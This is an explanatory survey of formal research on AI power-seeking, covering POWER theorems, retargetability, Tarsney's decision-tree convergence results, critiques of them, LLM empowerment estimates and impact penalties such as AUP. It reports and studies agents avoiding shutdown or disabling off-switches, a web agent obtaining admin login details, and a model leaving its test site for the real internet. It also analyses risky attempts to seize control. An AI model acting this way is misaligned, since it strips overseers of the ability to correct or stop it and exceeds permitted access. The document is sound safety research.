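POWER describes what an agent could achieve if it always made the best possible choice, even if the agent has no way of knowing which choice is best. Under some policy, any given person buys a winning lottery ticket, but people don't have the power to win the lottery, because they don't know which ticket will win. An optimal agent also knows its environment completely, so a map or a tip isn't useful to it. POWER therefore leaves out information, one of the main resources on Omohundro's list.

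Turner and colleagues deal with this in an appendix by replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. They describe an environment with five final states, two of which are almost impossible to find because each requires one exact action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random starts with a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it has found the three easy final states, and to 5/6 if it knows all five, so the agent can gain power by learning. What the agent knows also affects which branch gives it more power. One branch leads to two easy final states, and the other leads to the third easy one and both hidden ones. An agent that has found only the easy states has more power on the first branch, while an optimal agent has more on the second.

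Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that agents act optimally. They require only that the decision procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose Pac-Man can end in death, with a cherry or with an apple, and the utilities of the three are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility chooses death under two of the six possible orders and a fruit under the other four, so each order that leads to death can be paired with two that lead to survival. In general, if each setting that favours the smaller set of outcomes can be paired with $n$ distinct settings that favour the larger set, at least $n$ times as many settings favour the larger set. An agent that chooses death whatever its settings is not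 retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli apply this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for the items will send it elsewhere. An algorithm that could reach three more rooms would go for the sword if someone swapped its reward with the key's. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods are more retargetable, and speculate that they will eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world. The link between skill and retargetability is plausible, since a method that can train only one behaviour isn't very useful. The speculation about power-seeking still depends on counting settings equally, although developers choose settings with some care.

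Training also selects among goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider all the reward functions for which an agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned to seek either one. They assume the agent learns one of these reward functions at random, then put it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

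Rewards in states that the agent never visited don't affect its behaviour in training, so we can permute them and the resulting goals will still be compatible with that behaviour. Suppose a goal favours shutdown, and the agent could instead reach any of $n$ states that it can keep revisiting. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states produces a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. There are $n$ such swaps, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when $n = 9$.

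The assumptions Krakovna and Kramar list include that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The assumption that the goal is chosen at random looks the hardest to defend. Neural networks are useful because they extend patterns from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. Even the failure in CoinRun was systematic, since agents ran to the end of the level when the coin was somewhere else. A network that had learned to accept shutdown in many training situations might well accept it in a new one too, but the theorem would still count all the goals that favor avoiding it there.

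Turner's view of the original theorems has changed. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward adjusts a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward afterwards. Turner now considers optimal policies a misleading starting point for thinking about alignment, and regrets dismissing critics who said so at the time. Turner still defends the narrower claim that we may learn something from the theorems about systems that plan with goals they represent internally. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given trained system does that.

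### Estimating and increasing empowerment in language models

Since 2025, researchers have been measuring the influence of language-model agents, which act by writing text such as web commands. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate how many bits of information an agent's actions carry about its later situation. Their measure, effective empowerment, is based on the actions the agent actually takes rather than the best it could take, so abilities it never uses do not count.

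Their method, EELMA, turns text into numerical summaries. It then scores how well a later observation fits the current one, with and without knowledge of the action. The average difference between the two scores measures the action's influence. In two simple games where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states well, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. On a small grid, agents had the least influence when immovable boxes shut them in and the most when they could push the boxes. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment on the grid from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

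In the experiment most relevant to resources, Song and colleagues modified a shopping website so that an agent had to find the administrator's login details on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. The negative value is an approximation error, since true mutual information is never negative. The estimate was higher when the agent gained access to much more of the site, even though the task gave no reward for logging in. Calling a password a resource for an agent should rest on evidence of this kind.

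The estimates are less reliable as a guide to useful ability. They tracked success in three of four areas of a web-browsing test, but not in shopping tasks, where the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. One Qwen model had a high estimate on Reddit tasks while failing them, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for the real internet. In a customer-service test, the smallest models had the highest estimates because they made up invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. Song and colleagues point out that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones, and that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide.

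Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, use the idea to train an assistant that increases a person's empowerment instead of its own. When programmers write routine code, their next words are easy to predict and so carry little information about how the program will turn out. Ellis and colleagues therefore train an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. From existing programs, they select the longest continuation that satisfies

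$$-\log \hat{\pi}(\text{continuation} \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is a language model's estimate of the continuation's probability and $\eta$ is a threshold. The method needs no human ratings and no guess about what the programmer is trying to build.

In simulations where another language model played the programmer, this training almost tripled the average success rate compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Ellis and colleagues also ran a study with 18 people, using a much looser threshold. Fourteen preferred the new assistant to an untrained model limited to short suggestions. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, and people accepted 8.1% of them. The untrained model made 333, and people accepted 6.2%. All the tasks were competition-style programming problems, which are tidier than most real code.

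The method is less closely connected to empowerment than its name suggests. The more predictable a person's next words are, the less they can influence the program, so predictable text is unimportant in this sense. But unpredictable text, such as an odd variable name, may be unimportant too. The training never measures what the programmer can do afterwards.

Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would be a general power-seeking agent. They think their method avoids this risk because it concerns the human's influence. It does matter whether the formula uses the assistant's actions or a human's, and it also matters which human's. An assistant that increased one programmer's empowerment by locking colleagues out of a shared project could score well, because the calculation leaves out the colleagues' lost options.

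## All-purpose means: Tarsney's decision trees and the sceptics

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that moves resources between regions, and POWER is defined for one that collects a reward at every step. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a result that needs neither assumption. The agent can have any goals about final outcomes, and power is its ability to influence the chances of different outcomes. On this view, money, energy or computing power is an all-purpose means if it helps the agent whatever its goals are.

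### Trees and lotteries

A decision tree has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, chance nodes, where the branch is random with fixed probabilities, and final outcomes at the ends. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at every choice node, which may include tossing a coin to decide. Each strategy produces a lottery, a probability distribution over the final outcomes. The part of the tree that follows an action is a subtree $t$, and $\mathcal{L}(t)$ is the set of lotteries the agent could get from there using different strategies.

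Suppose a town will build a library, a park or a car park on an empty site, and an agent can campaign for one of them. With a small budget, the campaign gives its chosen project a 50% chance and each of the others 25%. With a large budget, the figures are 80% and 10%. Each campaign is therefore a lottery over the three projects, and the agent can get any mixture of the lotteries its budget allows by choosing its campaign at random. If we draw all possible lotteries as a triangle, with each corner representing a guaranteed project, the small budget's lotteries form a small triangle in the middle and the large budget's lotteries form a bigger triangle around it.

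An agent that maximises expected utility judges a subtree by the best lottery in it. Tarsney assumes that the agent is of this kind, though without accepting that coherence arguments prove advanced systems will be. To represent ignorance about its goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
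- It is regular, which means that every region of utility functions with some volume has some probability.
- The chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

The distribution can otherwise take any form. Most utilities might be close to 1, for example, or close to 0. A "random agent" has such a utility function and chooses at random when options tie.

Tarsney then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. A ranking of subtrees is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two subtrees is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

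### Widening the set of lotteries

The simplest way for a subtree $t_i$ to give more power than another subtree $t_j$ is inclusion, $\mathcal{L}(t_j) \subset \mathcal{L}(t_i)$, which means that $t_i$ offers every lottery that $t_j$ offers and at least one more.

This ranking is strictly convergent. No agent strictly prefers the smaller set, because its best lottery is in the larger set too. Some agents strictly prefer the larger set. To see this, let $l$ be a lottery that only the larger set contains. Because the agent can mix its strategies, the smaller set is convex, so a flat boundary separates it from $l$. That boundary corresponds to a utility function under which $l$ is better than anything in the smaller set by at least some amount $\delta$. Changing each outcome's utility by less than $\delta/2$ leaves $l$ ahead, so there is a whole region of such utility functions, which has positive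 probability by regularity. Agents with these utility functions choose the larger set, and every other agent either chooses it too or is indifferent and tosses a coin. A random agent therefore chooses the larger set more than half the time.

It need not always do so. If extra money helped campaigns for the library and the park but not for the car park, an agent that cared only about the car park would have a 50% chance of getting it with either budget, so it would be indifferent to the money.

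Interiority is more demanding, because it requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, as the large budget's triangle does. It is absolutely convergent. Every lottery close enough to the agent's best lottery in the smaller set is available in the larger set. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, it can therefore improve on that best lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. A random agent has probability 0 of valuing all outcomes equally, so it chooses the larger set with probability 1.

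The condition is strict because a lottery that rules out an outcome lies on the edge of the triangle, where nothing can surround it. If the small budget were already enough to rule out the car park, no larger budget would give more power in this sense.

Neither relation can compare lobbyists who specialise in different projects. Suppose the first lobbyist can get the agent a 1/2 chance of a library, 1/3 of a park and 1/6 of a car park. The second offers a choice between two lotteries. One gives the library 1/3, the park 1/2 and the car park 1/6, and the other gives the park 2/3 and the library and the car park 1/6 each. Tarsney's third relation, permuted inclusion, ignores which outcome is which. It ranks the second lobbyist higher because swapping the library and the park turns the first lobbyist's lottery into one of the second's, and the second also offers another.

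Yet a random agent is no more likely to hire the second lobbyist. The car park's chance is the same in every lottery, so an agent hires the first lobbyist if it prefers the library and the second if it prefers the park. By symmetry, the two preferences are equally likely. The second lobbyist's extra offer appeals only to agents that would have hired that lobbyist anyway. Permuted inclusion is therefore only weakly convergent. A random agent is equally likely to prefer a set or its relabelled copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive.

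Strict convergence returns if the second lobbyist can improve on the relabelled lottery in every direction, a relation Tarsney calls permuted interiority. An agent that slightly prefers the library might then switch to the second lobbyist to make a car park less likely, while no agent would switch the other way. An agent set on the library might still hire the first lobbyist.

| Relation | What the higher-ranked option offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
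| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | All the other's lotteries, and more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | All the other's lotteries, and more in every direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, and more in every direction | More than half the time |

### When money, energy and compute qualify

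Tarsney gives money, energy and compute as examples of resources that could give an agent more power in the sense of interiority, but adds that this "involves quite a bit of idealization". To give this kind of power, a resource has to improve the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Money doesn't do this if one of the outcomes can't be bought. Extra compute may help an agent prove a theorem or design a drug, but not keep a promise it has already broken. In such cases the resource still gives the agent more power in the sense of inclusion, and a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.

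Even inclusion requires that the agent lose nothing by having the resource. An agent with money meets this condition if it can give the money away and return to exactly where it was. But someone who wins a fortune and gives it away may still have relatives who ask for loans, and a company that builds an enormous data centre can't easily go back to being too small for regulators to notice. If having the resource closes off even one lottery, neither option includes the other.

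When interiority does hold, agents will also take risks to get the resource. An agent that wants only the library has a 50% chance of success with the small budget and 80% with the large one. To get the large budget, it would accept a risk $p$ of ending up with the car park as long as $p$ is below 37.5%, because $(1-p) \times 0.8$ is then greater than 0.5. If it liked the park nine-tenths as much as the library, it would accept a risk of only about 19%. Tarsney's general result is that every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept some risk, though the acceptable risk may be tiny for some agents.

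Survival fits the same pattern if we assume, as Tarsney does, that a surviving agent could get the one lottery available to a destroyed agent by doing nothing. This isn't always true of an AI system, since its operators might replace it if it shut down but not if it stayed on and did nothing.

### Free information

POWER could not capture the value of information, because an optimal agent already knows its environment. In a decision tree, learning something can widen the set of lotteries available to the agent. Suppose an agent must submit the library plan to one of two committees, and doesn't know which one approves such plans 80% of the time and which 20%. Whatever it does, the chance of approval is 50%. If it can first find out which committee is which, it can get any chance of approval from 20% to 80%. This helps an agent that wants to stop the library as much as one that wants it built.

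The general result is Good's theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Suppose an agent can choose among acts $A_1, \dots, A_n$ now, or first learn at no cost which of the answers $E_k$ to some question is true. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof, which comes down to one inequality:

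$$\max_j \sum_k p(E_k)\, EU(A_j \mid E_k) \;\le\; \sum_k p(E_k)\, \max_j EU(A_j \mid E_k)$$

The left side is the value of choosing an act before learning the answer, and the right side is the value of learning the answer first and then choosing the best act for it. For an agent that wants the library, with a utility of 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.8. The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the answer. The informed agent can't expect to do worse because, in the statistician Leonard Savage's words, "the person is free to ignore the observation". Tarsney uses the same reasoning to show that free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries.

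The theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing to learn. In the committee example, the information is worth 0.3 to an agent that wants the library, so the agent should refuse it if getting it takes time and money worth more than that.

Learning can also change the value of the acts themselves. In Schwarz's example, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography could first find out who the novel's villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so they reasonably prefer not to find out.

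Other people may also react to what an agent knows. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a game by Martin Osborne, recast here as a story about a landowner and a builder. The landowner decides whether to commit some land to a joint project. The builder chooses a standard design or one of two special designs, only one of which suits the soil. If the landowner commits, they each get 2 from the standard design. The right special design gives the builder 3 and the landowner nothing, and the wrong one gives both nothing. If the landowner doesn't commit, the landowner gets 1 whichever design the builder chooses, and the builder gets 0.2 from the standard design, 0.3 from the right special design and nothing from the wrong one.

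If neither knows what the soil is like, the builder does best with the standard design, because guessing at a special design would yield 1.5 on average. The landowner commits, and both get 2. If the builder learns what the soil is like and the landowner knows that the builder has learned it, the builder will pick the right special design, so the landowner doesn't commit. The builder then gets 0.3, which is 1.7 less than before, even though the information was free. If the builder had learned it in secret, the landowner would have committed and the builder would have got 3.

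Wheeler also cites the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers may refuse to buy at all because they know that dealers know more. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) notes that a player can lose by becoming better informed even when the game has a single equilibrium both before and after the player learns more.

An AI system could also face people who have studied its program. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent that wants paperclips and that received 100 of them yesterday if a flawless analysis of its code predicted that it would hand over one at the end. It can give up 90 now to avoid learning the prediction. If it learns the prediction, it will see no reason to hand over a paperclip at the end, so it expects to have received nothing. If it doesn't learn the prediction, and it is an evidential decision theorist (it chooses whatever it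 would be gladdest to learn it had chosen), it will hand over the paperclip and expect to finish with 9. It therefore gives up the 90 to stay ignorant. If it could bind itself in advance to handing over the paperclip, it would finish with 99 and have no need to avoid the information.

In these cases, information doesn't meet the condition that makes it a resource in Tarsney's framework. An agent that learns a fact loses access to a lottery it had before, because ignoring the fact doesn't make others treat the agent as uninformed.

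### Options that no ranking covers

Inclusion and interiority are also very demanding. Tarsney accepts that they will rarely, if ever, rank a real agent's options, since most choices close off something. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what random agents will choose.

Suppose the town has ten plans for the site instead of three. A veto lets the agent rule out one plan, after which the other nine are equally likely. A campaign budget lets it raise one plan's chance to 3/12 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one plan and 0 for the rest, gets an expected utility of 0.25 from the budget and 0.11 from the veto. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one plan and 1 for the rest, gets 1 from the veto and 0.92 from the budget.

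A symmetric distribution can make nearly all agents hard to please, or nearly all easy to please. A measure that ranks either the budget or the veto higher is therefore wrong about one of these populations. A measure that ranks them equally also fails, because weak convergence would then require the two choices to be equally likely. The proof works for three or more outcomes.

Averaging over goals, as POWER does, gives a complete ranking only once someone has chosen a distribution of goals. If each plan's utility is an independent draw between 0 and 1, the average value is about 0.57 for the budget and 0.55 for the veto. The budget is then the greater resource, but a population of easily pleased agents would choose the veto.

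The ranking problem matters less for an agent that could achieve absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing can be worth more than this to an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goals. Tarsney points out that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change their expected utility only slightly. We should therefore be able to predict more from convergence about a system with a good chance of controlling everything than about one surrounded by strong rivals.

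The agent's goals matter again once the attempt is risky. Suppose an attempt to take full control gives the agent its favourite plan if it succeeds and its least favourite if it fails. The hard-to-please agent with the campaign budget should try if the chance of success is above 25%. The easy-to-please agent with the same budget should try only if the chance is above 92%, and with a veto it has nothing to gain from trying. Tarsney names the probability of such attempts as the most interesting thing to calculate next, and notes that it depends on well-motivated assumptions about the agent's goals.

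### Is the value of power true by definition?

Gallow objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost, more of it is bound to be useful. But the same is true of free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena, and no one infers from this that superintelligent machines will wield birthday candles.

Tarsney replies that the results, though elementary, are more informative than this. Inclusion and interiority don't mention the agent's own ends, so we can sometimes apply them without knowing what those ends are. The results also imply that agents may take risks for power, and they cover more specific claims about survival, information and resources. This answers the charge of triviality, but the hard part remains, because the theorem can't show that some actual sum of money or amount of compute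 widens the agent's lotteries in every direction.

Something can also be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow doesn't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail. Even having more options has drawbacks, such as the effort of choosing and other people's resentment. Tarsney's trees can represent all these drawbacks, but once they do, the richer option will usually lack some lottery that the poorer one has, and the two will be unranked.

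Gallow's most damaging point is that an agent may care how it got somewhere as well as where it ends up. One that wants to calculate digits of π, for example, might hate to stop to gather resources. If each outcome records which choice led to it, two options never share an outcome, so neither can include the other's lotteries. Interiority fails too, since every lottery now assigns zero probability to the outcomes that follow the other choice. Permuted interiority fails for the same reason if we apply its definition strictly. Only permuted inclusion remains, and it guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the less powerful one.

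Tarsney considers a similar case, in which agents are averse to seeking power as such. Tarsney accepts that absolute convergence would then fail, but suggests that someone who doesn't know an agent's goals should think an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. The two possibilities would cancel out, and agents might still choose power more often than not. That seems a fair way to treat ignorance, but it doesn't apply to a system whose developers have trained it to avoid power.

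Gallow also draws desires at random, but assumes that how much an agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. This doesn't contradict Tarsney, because a one-off act produces a single lottery, and power in Tarsney's sense requires further choices. When there are further choices, Gallow finds a bias towards having more of them. If an agent is offered five prizes, one a day, and can take only one, it passes up the first 80% of the time, because the best prize is probably among the other four.

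Gallow finds two other biases, towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many cases, towards keeping one's current desires, but none towards gathering resources or staying alive. In one example, an agent can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin by playing, so an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is more likely to play than to stay safe. The number of later choices is therefore a poor substitute for survival as a measure of power. Tarsney's relations don't rank the two options, because playing gives up the certainty of staying alive.

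*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid distributions over goals by treating the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goals. But it accepts Gallow's point that knowing the direction of an incentive, without its size, isn't enough to make a prediction.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about AI risk tend to run together. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Thorstad would find money useful but also cares about other people, fairness and the law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even if there were no risk of being caught. Very few people who want money also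 want to rule the world.

Thorstad's paper criticizes Turner and colleagues' theorems rather than Tarsney's, but the distinction between pursuit and catastrophe applies to both. Interiority supports the claim about pursuit, for random agents with suitable options, but not the claim about catastrophe, because one agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves to future work the question of when agents would gain by disempowering others.

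Thorstad also doubts that we learn much by swapping an agent's values around. In one example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to write down the opposite values just as easily doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have had them, and listing more crimes wouldn't make a criminal life more likely. Trivial differences between states can also distort the result, as with the castaway's banknotes. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which an agent might count sheep. If the network is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

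Tarsney's symmetry condition has the same weakness. Under permuted inclusion, choosing which of 1,000 sheep to count last ranks above choosing among three important outcomes. To avoid this, we need to know which differences the agent might care about.

Tarsney largely agrees, defending one premise of the argument for catastrophic risk without claiming that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. The results matter for risk if training can't reliably remove a default tendency to seek power, or if developers can't be sure before deployment that it has. In either case, Tarsney thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

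Thorstad replies that slightly wrong goals wouldn't be enough. A system that gives a little too much weight to whether people drink green tea has misaligned goals but no reason to overthrow anyone. The catastrophic claim needs agents that give human disempowerment far too little weight, or give something else so much weight that it outweighs everything people would lose. As evidence that AI systems don't have such goals, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a capable agent would do with real opportunities. But Thorstad is right that the theorems don't provide evidence on this point either, and that someone has to find out what goals trained systems actually have.

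## Resources in penalties for side effects

A trained system's goals may not be quite the ones its designers intended. Turner asks whether people could build capable agents that have limited impact and don't seek power, even before fully solving that problem. Such an agent would do its task without breaking things or gathering resources it doesn't need.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the rest of the environment. Nobody can write out the second part in full, as the examples of the vase and the electrical sockets illustrate. But people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a penalty for changing the environment is a rough substitute for that part.

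A ban on irreversible changes would be too strict. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. An impact penalty lets the agent break them if the reward for the omelette is large enough. To define such a penalty, a designer needs a baseline state to compare with the actual one, and a measure of the difference between them.

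### Two measures of change

An early penalty was based on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking another ninety-nine.

Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, which charges the agent for every state that has become harder to reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

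$$\rho(x;y) = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs under policy $\pi$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty for being in state $s$ instead of the baseline state $s'$ is the average loss over the set of all states, $\mathcal{S}$:

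$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\rho(s';y) - \rho(s;y),\; 0\big)$$

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is the method that Turner and colleagues proposed for cases like the factory robot and its widget machine. It uses a set $\mathcal{R}$ of auxiliary goals, which nobody asks the agent to pursue, and counts gains as well as losses:

$$d_{AU}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V^*_R(s') - V^*_R(s)\big|$$

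Krakovna's group compares the two measures in this form. The original adds up the changes and divides the sum by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so that the units of reward don't matter.

Turner's group drew the auxiliary goals at random because they reasoned that abilities tend to rise and fall together. Someone on a hike, for example, is further from the airport, which makes anything they might want to do there harder. A penalty based on random goals might therefore still preserve the ability to pursue the intended one.

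### A box in a corner

Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure in a gridworld, a small world of squares, where a box blocks a robot's way. The robot's quickest route is to push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. The robot can also take a longer route by pushing the box to the right, and can bring the box back later.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only the box's three positions matter. The robot can push the box right or down in one move, and bringing it back from the right takes three moves. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reachabilities are:

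| Position of the box | If the robot waits | After a push to the right | After a push into the corner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Right | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Corner | 0.9 | 0.66 | 1 |

Relative reachability averages the losses, which gives 0.17 for the push to the right and 0.63 for the push into the corner. For AUP, suppose three auxiliary goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 the first time the box is in a particular position. The values are then the same as the reachabilities, but AUP also counts the one position that each push has brought closer, so its penalties are 0.20 and 0.67.

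The difference between the two pushes is 0.46 under both measures. If the longer route earns two fewer points of reward, then under either measure the robot takes it when the penalty's weight is above about 4.3.

### A key on a conveyor belt

Now suppose a conveyor belt is about to carry away the only key to a storeroom. The storeroom is a fourth state, and reaching it is a fourth auxiliary goal. The robot can never get in if it waits, but it can be inside in three moves if it grabs the key, so grabbing the key raises the value of that goal from 0 to 0.73. Relative reachability gives no penalty, because nothing else becomes harder to reach. AUP gives a penalty of a quarter of 0.73, or 0.18, which is slightly more than the 0.15 it would now give for pushing the box to the right.

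If the key were lying on the floor instead, a robot that waited could still pick it up on the next move. The value of the storeroom goal would be 0.66 before the robot picked up the key and 0.73 after, and the penalty would be a tenth as large. AUP therefore penalizes taking a useful object mainly when the agent would otherwise have lost the chance to get it. Similarly, POWER hardly changes when a patient agent picks up something within reach.

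Turner and colleagues penalised gains because of shutdown. An agent that expects to be shut down can do more for almost any goal by preventing the shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to leave its off-switch working. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in an off-switch gridworld. When they compared the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had never acted, the agent disabled the switch under versions of both measures that counted only losses, but not under versions that also counted gains. Whether a measure counts gains therefore matters more here than whether it is based on states or goals. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising gains can also hinder desirable changes.

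Comparing an action with a single step of waiting isn't enough to stop an agent from disabling its off-switch. Suppose an agent will shut down in two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.996$, staying on forever is worth 250. But an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now incurs a penalty of only 1. Turner and colleagues instead compare acting once and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. The comparison then includes the shutdown, and the penalty is about 250.

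### How the baseline decides what counts

The most obvious baseline is the state in which the agent started, but using it penalizes the agent for any later change, even one it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Under this baseline, both relative reachability and AUP led the agent to take the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it, because the starting state could not be restored afterwards.

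The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Measuring side effects against this baseline gives the agent no reason to interfere with a person's meal, but it does give the agent a reason to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation.

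Turner and colleagues therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase and has no reason to put it back. But anything the agent already holds is now part of the baseline. So AUP penalizes the robot for taking the storeroom key and again for handing it to someone who walks away with it, because losing the key reduces the robot's abilities.

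Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that leaves the house to go shopping. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it does not reduce the penalty. Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If a self-driving car would crash whenever its controller did nothing, then spilling coffee on the seats adds no penalty, because the crash would have ruined them anyway.

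### How the auxiliary goals decide what counts

Under AUP, an object is a resource if it makes at least one auxiliary goal easier to achieve. An agent whose auxiliary goals are all about furniture is penalized for filling a bank account only if it could use the money to move, buy or protect furniture. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and using those skills as the auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The penalty would then cover vases, messes and factory equipment without anyone having to list forbidden acts.

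Relative reachability still requires a choice of this kind. It averages over all states, but someone has to decide what counts as a separate state, and people care about some states far more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. They also considered penalizing lost empowerment, but an agent that made one state unreachable and another reachable could keep its empowerment the same and incur no penalty.

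*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards the agent for staying able to do tasks it might receive later. This makes the idea of a resource more concrete, because a designer may find it easier to say what a household robot might have to do next week than what it must not damage. Lindner and colleagues argue that all these methods still need some notion of value, because the size of a change doesn't determine whether it is good or bad.

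### Results in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) with 30 random auxiliary goals in five gridworlds. Agents earned 1 point for finishing the task. If they caused a particular side effect, they lost 2 points on a score they couldn't see. In the off-switch world, the best result was for the agent to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished.

| Agent | Box in corner | Bumping into a person | Off-switch | Putting the vase back | Blocking a pallet meant for a person |
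| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| AUP | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, losses only | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |

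The AUP agents in the table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. An AUP agent that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test because it compared its actions with only one step of waiting. In the box world, five random auxiliary goals were enough, which supports the idea that abilities rise and fall together. Turner's group expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains.

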